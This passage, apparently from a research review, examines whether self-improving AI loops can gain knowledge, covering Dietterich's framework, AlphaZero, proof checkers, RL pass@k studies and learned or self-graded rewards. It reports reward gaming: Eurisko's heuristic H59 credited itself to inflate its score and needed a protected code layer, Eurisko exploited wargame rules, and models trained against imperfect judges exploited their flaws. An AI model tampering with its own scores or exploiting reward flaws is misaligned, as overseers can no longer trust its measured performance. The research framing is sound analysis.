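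Rosenbloom and Aasman, members of the Soar group, replied within Dietterich's own framework in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*. They imagine an agent that believes dolphins are fish but can construct the explanation that dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. When someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded, the agent has grounds to believe the explanation and can store it as a rule. In the extreme case, an agent could start with a generator for every possible piece of knowledge, believe none of it, and learn anything by using outside examples to choose what to believe.

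The new knowledge in this reply still depends on the outside examples, but the reply shows that a mechanism for storing deductions can play a part in learning facts. The extreme case resembles a language model paired with a verifier. The model can easily generate many statements, and the verifier provides a reason to believe some of them.

In 1986 Dietterich counted AM as a program that gained knowledge without any input, because it conjectured things it had not deduced. The same paper describes an imaginary program that generates random sentences and believes any that are consistent with its other beliefs, which also gains knowledge in this sense. In the rewritten analysis, Dietterich counts a source of randomness as an input and holds that a deterministic program without inputs cannot gain knowledge, since with unlimited computing it could have reached the same beliefs at the start. The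 earlier usage is too generous for judging self-improvement, because the random-sentence program counts as gaining knowledge even though it has no evidence that its new beliefs are true.

### Go, theorems and the cost of search

The rival view is that closure matters much less than the computation needed to derive what is inside it. The rules of Go determine who wins from every position if both sides play perfectly, but there are about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about $2 \times 10^{152}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

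AlphaZero keeps this computation manageable with a neural network that estimates, for a given position, who will win and which moves are worth exploring. A search uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game, so the next search starts from better estimates.

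In 2017 David Silver and colleagues reported how far this process went in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. It began with random moves, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. With search, it reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, reached 3,055.

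With unlimited time to search, the program would have played perfectly before its first training game. On Dietterich's definition, its whole rise from random moves to superhuman play is therefore symbol-level learning. This use of "knowledge" is consistent, but a limit on knowledge in this sense does little to limit ability.

The same holds for mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a theorem only if it follows from the supplied axioms and definitions, so every theorem a loop proves this way was in the closure from the beginning. The closure is also harder to exhaust than the game of Go. If a program could compute an upper limit on the length of any statement's shortest proof, it could decide whether the statement is a theorem by checking every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for general mathematics. So for any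 method of computing such limits in advance, some short theorems have only proofs that are longer than the limit.

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) sketches a closed loop that works inside such a system. An agent writes statements and proofs, a proof checker tests them, and the agent earns a reward for each new proof of an item from a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures. It can also store lemmas, intermediate results for use in later proofs. It might learn to break theorems into more reusable lemmas and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about the distribution of primes. The example is hypothetical, and the loop would run forever if the conjecture had no proof from the axioms. However, Dietterich's argument does not rule out such a loop.

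Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gave a smaller demonstration in 2024, when it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It trained by searching for proofs in Lean, and during the contest it generated variations of each problem and trained on the proofs it found for them. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have nine hours for the whole set. The system spent all of that time finding results that the axioms already implied.

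AlphaProof's checked proofs are good evidence that computation can let a system prove more, even though what its axioms imply does not change. They are weaker evidence about loops that start from nothing, since AlphaProof began with a pretrained language model and practised on problems written by people. Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

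### Facts that computing cannot supply

Dietterich treats an agent's knowledge as the set of possible worlds consistent with everything the agent believes. Suppose the agent wants to know the melting point of a new alloy, which is 640 °C in some of those worlds and 655 °C in others. The agent can't work out which is right by reasoning alone, so someone has to heat a sample.

It is less clear how much of chemistry can be deduced without new data. Quantum mechanics constrains melting points, so an agent with the right equations and constants might calculate one given enough computing time. But those equations and constants came from earlier measurements. Practical calculations also use approximations whose errors chemists discover by experiment, and a real sample may contain impurities that nobody has listed.

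The data-processing inequality is the general form of this limit. Let $M$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the data a system has about it, and $Y$ anything the system computes from $X$ alone, such as a summary, a trained model or that model's outputs. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;X),$$

where $I(M;X)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $M$.

For example, suppose a bag contains equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins, and someone draws one at random. Identifying which kind it is takes one bit of information. One toss supplies about 0.31 bits on average. A system can summarize the result, train a model on it, and have the model generate a million imaginary tosses, but it will still have at most 0.31 bits about the coin. A second real toss brings the total to about 0.55 bits.

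The inequality applies to every reasoner, but it often measures the wrong thing for one with limited computing power. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. Because the number determines its factors, anyone who has read it already has all the information about them in this sense, and working them out adds zero bits. The same is true of a 600-digit number, but nobody is known to be able to factor a well-chosen number of that size, and much internet encryption depends on that difficulty.

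In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes such limits into account. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods a reasoner can use. Write $H_{\mathcal V}(M \mid X)$ for the lowest average value of $-\log f(M \mid X)$ that any method $f$ in the set achieves, and $H_{\mathcal V}(M)$ for the lowest it achieves without seeing $X$. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to M) = H_{\mathcal V}(M) - H_{\mathcal V}(M \mid X).$$

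If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information and processing can't increase it, but processing can increase it when $\mathcal{V}$ is limited. For example, writing the factors "89 and 97" next to 8,633 helps a reasoner that can read but can't factor. AlphaZero's training similarly lets the network approximate, in a single pass, consequences that were available only through an enormous search.

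### Whether a closed loop improves or degrades

Schaul and Hector Zenil reach opposite-sounding conclusions about closed loops, mostly because they assume different things about what is inside them.

Schaul considers a learning agent in a closed system. An outside observer judges how well the agent does, but those judgments never enter the system. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability the observer wants if it gets good enough feedback, broad enough experience, and enough memory and computing power.

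The feedback has to contain enough information to learn from and remain consistent with the observer's standard. This is hard to achieve because reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour but not the feedback. If the reward is wrong in some situation, more training only makes the agent better at exploiting the error.

Good feedback is not enough, since the agent may never try the behaviour that would earn the reward. In Go, for example, coverage can be missing even though the feedback is perfect. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program that learned mainly from self-play. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games by setting up large circular groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. The rules implied the right answers, but KataGo's own games had apparently not taught it to handle those positions. Schaul largely sets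 aside the remaining condition, memory and computing power, because he assumes both will keep growing.

Of Schaul's conditions, the one on feedback almost entirely determines whether a closed loop can learn the alloy's melting point. The reward can track the true melting point only if the system already contains a measurement or an accurate simulator, so the information was there when someone set the system up. Schaul's claim is therefore compatible with Dietterich's. In effect, Schaul claims that a closed loop can master whatever its built-in feedback can judge, which may be far more than its agent can do at the start.

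Schaul does not think the usual ways of training language models in 2024 met these conditions. Predicting the next word is grounded in real text but can't go beyond it. Human preferences agree with what people want by definition, but collecting them opens the loop. A learned model of those preferences keeps the loop closed, but the agent can exploit it. Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", each narrow enough to have a reliable score, while another process chooses which games are worth playing. This is a plausible way to get broader coverage, but it moves the difficult judgment to the choice of games, and Schaul did not test the idea in a working system.

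Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, models a different kind of loop. Let $P$ be the true distribution of some data and $Q_t$ a model's distribution after $t$ rounds. In each round the model trains on the mixture

$$\alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of real data. If the model fits the mixture exactly, its distance from $P$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha_t$ per round. With a steady 10% of real data, about a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. With no real data, nothing pulls the model back towards the truth. Small sampling errors then accumulate, so it drifts at random and its outputs lose variety.

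Zenil is most interested in a loop that becomes more autonomous over time, so that the share of real data falls towards zero. In the exact case, the fraction of the original error left after $n$ rounds is the product of all the factors $1-\alpha_t$. Suppose the share is $1/t$ from the second round on. The product is then

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac1n,$$

so the error disappears. If the share is $1/t^2$, the product approaches one half, and half of the original error never goes away. The share falls to zero in both cases, but the sum of the shares grows without limit in the first and stays finite in the second. Zenil's original argument treated a vanishing share as enough to cause degradation, and the revised paper allows that it may be harmless when the sum diverges. A real loop would also have to control its sampling errors, for instance by drawing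 more samples in later rounds.

The model also assumes that the system trains on its own outputs as they come. A verifier changes that. If each output $x$ receives a weight $w(x)$, the training distribution becomes

$$Q_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,Q(x)}{Z_w},$$

where $Z_w$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the verifier gives correct solutions a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, the next round trains only on correct solutions, and accuracy can rise although no new human data has entered the loop. Zenil accordingly does not treat self-play under exact rules or training with a proof checker as closed loops of the kind that must degrade, and argues that any process that selects the data belongs to the learning system. Schaul puts the verifier inside the loop and Zenil counts it as a source of outside correction, but both depend on it for improvement.

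Zenil proposes searching for short programs that could have generated the data, instead of only matching its statistics. The data-processing inequality covers anything computed from the data, so this search can't escape it, although the original abstract says it does. The search may well find a pattern that a statistical learner missed, which would add usable information. But preferring short programs is an inductive leap in Dietterich's sense. If two equally short programs fit the data but disagree about the alloy, choosing between them still requires an experiment, such as heating the sample.

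### Where closure binds

Applying Dietterich's argument to a language model takes some care, because the model's training text contains contradictions. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the deductive closure of that text includes every possible statement. The argument is clearer when applied to the rules that a verifier enforces. The model proposes statements, and the verifier accepts those that follow from the rules. Whether training on the accepted statements lets the model reach results it could not reach before is a separate question, which has to be answered with evidence from sampling the model's answers.

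For games, theorems and the outputs of programs, closure limits what such a loop can ever establish, but search usually requires too much computation to get near that limit. One exception within mathematics is a question that the axioms leave open. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so no amount of search from those axioms will settle it. A loop could adopt a new axiom that settles it, but its proof checker could not test whether that axiom was a good choice.

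Closure is a much more practical obstacle when the answer depends on the physical world, as it does even in some work that looks purely computational. Whether a program returns the right answer follows from its code and the definition of the programming language, but its speed also depends on the chip it runs on, so an agent that times its own code gets new data from every test. Voyager likewise gets new data from Minecraft, because it does not have the game's source code and could not work out the results in advance.

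These loops avoid Dietterich's ceiling by taking in new observations, which relocates the limit to the supply of those observations. A better model can choose more informative experiments and extract more from each result, but each experiment still takes time, and one run in a furnace takes much longer than a simulated game of Go.

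## Whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled answers are wrong. Training may therefore do little more than make the base model's existing solutions more likely, much as chunking made Soar faster at problems it could already solve. Alternatively, what the model learns from easier problems may lead it to solutions that the base model would practically never find. Dietterich's version of this question assumed unlimited computing time, but researchers can test a practical version by sampling many answers from the base and trained models and counting the problems each one solves.

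### Counting solvable problems

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per sample, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

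$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. For example, if one of ten samples is correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5, because five samples picked at random include the correct one half the time. Putting $c/n = 0.1$ into the simpler formula gives 0.41, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The formula with the fraction is unbiased, which means its estimates are right on average.

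Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set with probability 0.01 per sample. After training, the model solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.5 per sample and never solves the rest. With one sample per problem, the base model scores 1% and the trained model 40%. With 256 samples, the base model scores $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%, while the trained model scores 80%. The base model's score overtakes the trained model's at 161 samples. Training has raised single-sample accuracy 40-fold, but the model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems, however many samples it draws.

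### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested these on six problem sets, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem on the hardest. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with images, where the starting models had already had some post-training.

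The trained models did better with one sample, and the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The team also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
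|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. So how much coverage was lost depended heavily on when training stopped. The team also compared six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier set, and all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at 256 samples. These figures better support the claim that training added little coverage than the claim that it always removes some.

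The results on individual problems are similar. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens on average, and found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. However, they tested only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token to which the base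 model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test shows that the base model gives the trained model's answers high probability on average, but it doesn't show that the base model would find the same solutions.

Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on answers written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every value of $k$ tested. This fits the data-processing inequality, since the teacher's answers add outside information. But it doesn't show how the teacher acquired its abilities, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

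### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses complicate the results on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1,024 of about 64%. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six such problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. They also saw base models catch up on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

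Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They defined a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its written reasoning are correct. They used another language model to grade each piece of reasoning three times, and inspected doubtful cases by hand. In one such case, the base model reached the right answer to a geometry problem, 480, after wrongly assuming a rhombus was a square.

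The comparison used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and a version of it trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 samples. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized their solutions. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

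The study's weak point is its judge. The judge's instructions listed missing steps as an error, so it may have rejected sound but terse solutions, which could favour a trained model that explains its work at greater length. It may also have passed flawed reasoning, which would probably help the base model, since that model produced more lucky guesses. The results are still good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates what the base model can do on AIME, though the measured size of the overstatement depends on the judge's accuracy.

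Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning that leads to it. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and 20% of the model's samples contain sound reasoning. The average reward is then

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

Samples with sound reasoning score 0.64 above this average, and flawed ones score 0.16 below it. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, although the verifier never checks it. The argument does not show that training produces solutions the base model lacks, because it applies only if the model already produces some sound samples. It also no longer applies once every answer to a problem is correct. In the team's training run, about 30% of the correct answers to a typical mastered problem still contained flawed reasoning.

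The two teams tested different trained models on programming, where pass@k is more reliable, and got different results. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model it was trained from on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark at up to 1,024 samples. In mathematics, a similar model trained from the same starting point showed no clear gain in coverage. The training method and the subject therefore both seem to affect whether coverage grows.

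### Problems with no first success

One explanation for the negative results is that training ended too early. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities on tasks it initially does poorly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. But the gains were uneven, and Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also reported some loss of pass@k. ProRL changed both the task mixture and the length of training, so its results do not isolate the effect of training longer.

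Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. The model writes a small program that reads a tape of coloured symbols and accepts or rejects it. The program can only remove a symbol from the front of the tape and branch on its colour, or add a symbol to the end. The researchers invented a programming language for these puzzles and generated new problems, so the model was unlikely to have seen solutions during pretraining.

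In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test problems with 128 samples each. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs produced no improvement, as expected when every sample fails. The team then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps and almost no programs were fully correct.

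The team succeeded by giving partial credit during a warm-up, then switching back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set.

This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can take a model past its starting point in practice. It does not prove that the original model could never succeed, since 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate as high as about 1 in 4,300. With the team's default settings, training also sampled about 350,000 programs during the 450-step plateau, far more than the initial test. But if rare successes had been enough, training that rewarded only full solutions should have had a better chance of working. Partial credit seems to have changed the model enough that it could find complete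 solutions.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model still solved nothing after the warm-up. The researchers also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on recognizing patterns of colours prepared the model for the target family, but practice on treating the colours as binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that training needs some external structure before rewards become informative on problems the model never solves. In these experiments, people supplied that structure by giving partial credit and choosing the practice problems.

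### Learning to combine skills

A model might also go beyond its base model by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using artificial functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model to predict each function's output separately, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to another's output. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions.

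When reinforcement learning used only single functions, the model became good at those but could not combine them. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not give it the general skill either. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task, provided that the model already knew that task's basic operations. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k gap shrinks only on tasks where the base model already does well, and that such tasks leave little room to detect a new skill.

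*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result with arithmetic problems linked in chains. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if the model had earlier seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it did not help, even though the model could solve each problem alone. The two studies differ in their tasks and models, but the difficulty of the practice problems may also matter. Yuan and colleagues trained on short combinations, which a model might sometimes get right by chance. A model that has never combined anything may almost never complete a chain of three.

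Researchers also rarely know everything a base model has seen, which makes it hard to distinguish a new combination from a memorized one. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this problem by using an artificial grammar with a known pretraining distribution. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) study the structure of a model's solutions, which a pass@k score does not show. The model must combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, and they describe each expression as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers and trees of shapes it had not met in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones.

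Training on combined problems also helps with more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69%, compared with 40% for one trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These scores are averages per attempt, so they show greater reliability but not whether the base model could have solved the same chains given many attempts.

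Combining skills has limits. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate practice on features such as gravity and moving containers. On some combinations of features it had not practised together, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. On problems that required spotting a different approach, such as those with special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly, its success rate stayed near zero.

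### Possible and affordable solutions

In principle, a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so with unlimited samples and a perfect verifier, even an untrained model would solve every problem that has a solution. By that standard, reinforcement learning could never add anything, just as a grandmaster could never learn anything about chess by Dietterich's definition. Pass@k avoids this problem by limiting the number of samples to k, much as Fagin and Halpern's proposal limits computing time, so whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base model depends on the choice of k.

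AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems within 64 samples, while its starting model solved none of them. The project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that the starting model later solved three of them within 1,024 samples and the other after 5,120. The trained model's advantage on these problems therefore depended on how many samples the starting model was given. The page also says that training can realistically find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but almost certainly can't find one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

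Making individual steps more likely can bring a solution that the base model almost never finds within reach of an ordinary number of attempts. Suppose a solution needs five steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then finds the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the full problem 59% of the time, and a later round of training could build on that solution. Over several rounds, the distinction between sharpening old abilities and learning new ones therefore becomes unclear.

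High pass@k is also useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. With a proof checker, it may be reasonable to make 256 attempts at a theorem to get one proof. A doctor with 256 suggested diagnoses and no quick way to test them would much prefer a model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt. But a self-improvement loop normally has a verifier during training, so it can use rare successes. Losing them as output variety falls during training may hurt the loop more than it hurts someone who wants a single answer.

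On current evidence, the base model strongly limits what ordinary training runs achieve, but models can exceed that limit. Standard training on mixed mathematics problems mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and sometimes makes it lose a few. Models have gone further when the problems or rewards gave them intermediate successes to learn from. Further progress therefore depends on a supply of problems just beyond what the model can already do, and on feedback that distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. Self-play in Go provides both automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player and almost every game has a winner.

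These results come mainly from small open models, many of them from the Qwen family, some of which improve even when their rewards are random. Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary test on a larger model, Mistral's Magistral Medium, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Mistral had released the model that June, and they reported the same pattern of little or no added coverage. This one comparison doesn't show what happens at much larger training budgets, and they don't rule out that more data and larger models would change the outcome.

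## Ungrounded evaluation: what verifiable rewards settle and what they leave open

The training runs that improved models the most all used a verifier that people supplied, such as a set of test cases. AM and Eurisko had nothing comparable for many of their decisions. AM had to rate how interesting concepts were, which no mechanical check can establish. Eurisko also had to determine which of its own heuristics deserved credit for its discoveries.

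### How AM and Eurisko kept score

Each reason that a heuristic gave for one of AM's tasks had a rating between 0 and 1,000, which came from a small formula that Lenat had written for that heuristic. AM combined the ratings $R_i$ into a priority for the task:

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}{1000}\right)\times\left(0.2\,W_{\text{action}}+0.3\,W_{\text{slot}}+0.5\,W_{\text{concept}}\right).$$

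The three $W$ terms are the Worths of the kind of action, the slot and the concept involved. In Lenat's example, AM considers checking the examples of prime numbers. Checking has a Worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the second bracket comes to 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648, so the priority is 408. AM also used the priority to set how long it would spend on the task, here about 41 seconds.

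Lenat described the formula as an ad hoc guess and concluded that its exact form hardly mattered. The source of the numbers mattered more. Lenat had set the Worths of actions and slots by hand, and AM could not write its own rating formulas. New concepts took their first Worth from the concepts that produced them. For example, squaring started at 600 because multiplication had a Worth of 600 when AM created squaring. AM also stored each reason as English text that it could compare only for an exact match, so the same reason in different words counted twice. AM could raise a rating when it found a striking pattern, as it did with primes, but Lenat had also supplied the criteria for what counted as striking.

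Eurisko kept two scores for many of its concepts. Worth measured how good something was in its own field, and MyWorth measured how useful the record of it had been to Eurisko. In the Traveller wargame, the energy gun started at 500 on both. Its Worth fell to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to resist it, so fleets that relied on it kept losing simulated battles. Its MyWorth fell to 400 because Eurisko's search for analogies between it and other weapons had produced nothing useful.

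The simulated battles gave Worth some grounding, but Eurisko could still attribute losses to the wrong cause. It inferred from the energy gun's losses that a weapon that cannot hit at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although the gun's range was not its main problem.

Heuristics were harder to score, because much of their value lay in the conjectures they led to. Eurisko recorded which heuristics had discovered each conjecture. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, added its own name to the discoverers of valuable conjectures. H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat's team had to monitor it closely to see why.

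This sort of thing was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify.

A protected layer stops a program from tampering with its scores, but a program can also score well by exploiting rules that work as written. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which made the first hit harmless. This was a good way to win a tournament but would be useless in designing a real ship. Lenat drew a similar lesson about simulators in general, that a program experimenting in a Newtonian simulator may discover Newton's laws but will not discover Einstein's.

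### What each kind of evaluator guarantees

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that modern loops use from most to least reliable, starting with proof checkers, followed by tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. The less reliable signals can cover a wider range of tasks. They observe that loops with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern has other possible explanations. Mathematics and programming have reliable checks, but they also have plentiful training data and let a system make thousands of attempts with little compute.

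A working proof checker never accepts a false proof. Even if only one attempt in a thousand is correct, the checker discards the other 999, so no false proof enters the next round of training. But it accepts a proof that 7 is less than 8 as readily as a proof of a deep theorem. A loop rewarded for every new proof could go on to prove that 8 is less than 9, then that 9 is less than 10, and never stop. A proof checker would have let AM confirm its conjectures, but AM would still have needed a way to decide which ones were interesting.

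Tests guarantee less, because a faulty program can pass them. A test can also reject a correct program, for instance by requiring a function name that wasn't in the instructions. If a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes. Training can fail even when the reward is accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which a model's accuracy on programming problems rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although its reward was a genuine pass-or-fail result.

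A learned judge, such as a language model that grades essays, can score almost anything. Early judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers like their own. This error rate may be tolerable in a single comparison but still cause problems in a loop, because training on the judge's scores makes its mistakes more common.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are good, and a judge passes 90% of these. The judge also passes the 5% of bad answers that use a certain trick, such as citing impressive but irrelevant sources. If the next version of the model reproduces only the answers that passed, the share of good answers rises from 1% to about 15%. All the remaining bad answers now use the trick and always pass, while good answers still fail 10% of the time. The share of good answers then drops to 14% after the second round and 7%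 after the tenth, even though the judge passes a growing share of all answers.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained language models against learned judges, using a larger learned judge as a stand-in for people's real preferences. The first rounds of training against an imperfect judge can therefore be very worthwhile, but it is hard to know when to stop because you can't tell from the judge's own scores that quality has peaked.

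### Models that grade themselves

The easiest reward signal to obtain is the model's own evaluation of its answers. One common method samples several answers to a problem, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards the samples that agree with it. This needs no answer key and works well if the model is usually right.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the majority answer is wrong. It compares the majority method with a softer one that rewards each answer according to its share of the samples. The table applies both methods to a made-up case in which a model answers the same problem eight times and the correct answer is 15.

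| Answer | Samples | Correct reward | Majority reward | Reward by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Under the majority method, seven of the eight samples get the opposite of the correct reward. The average error is 0.875, compared with about 0.59 for the softer method. But both methods give the wrong answer, 12, an above-average reward and the correct answer, 15, a below-average one. Both therefore make 12 more likely, though the softer method does so more slowly, and 12 will probably have a larger majority in the next round.

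Tan and colleagues tested which kinds of reward error do the most harm in a controlled experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems, starting from correct rewards and introducing errors in different ways. More errors slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying rewards closely to the model's own predictions strengthened learning when its majority answer was correct and reinforced its mistakes when it was not. When they trained models with real self-rewarding methods, errors built up and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

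As with H59, the thing being scored influences its own score. But Lenat's remedy would not help here, because the model would still earn rewards for agreeing with itself even if the code that counts the answers were in a protected layer and worked perfectly.

To remedy this, Tan and colleagues let several different models vote. When one model makes a confident mistake, the others often disagree, which reduces the reward for that mistake. Voting improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding method they tested and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. But it can only catch errors that the models do not share, and models trained on similar text may well share many.

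A model can also criticize its own work in words, without any training. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to revise their own answers ten times. The study covered 144 revision sequences on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the models received one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third revision.

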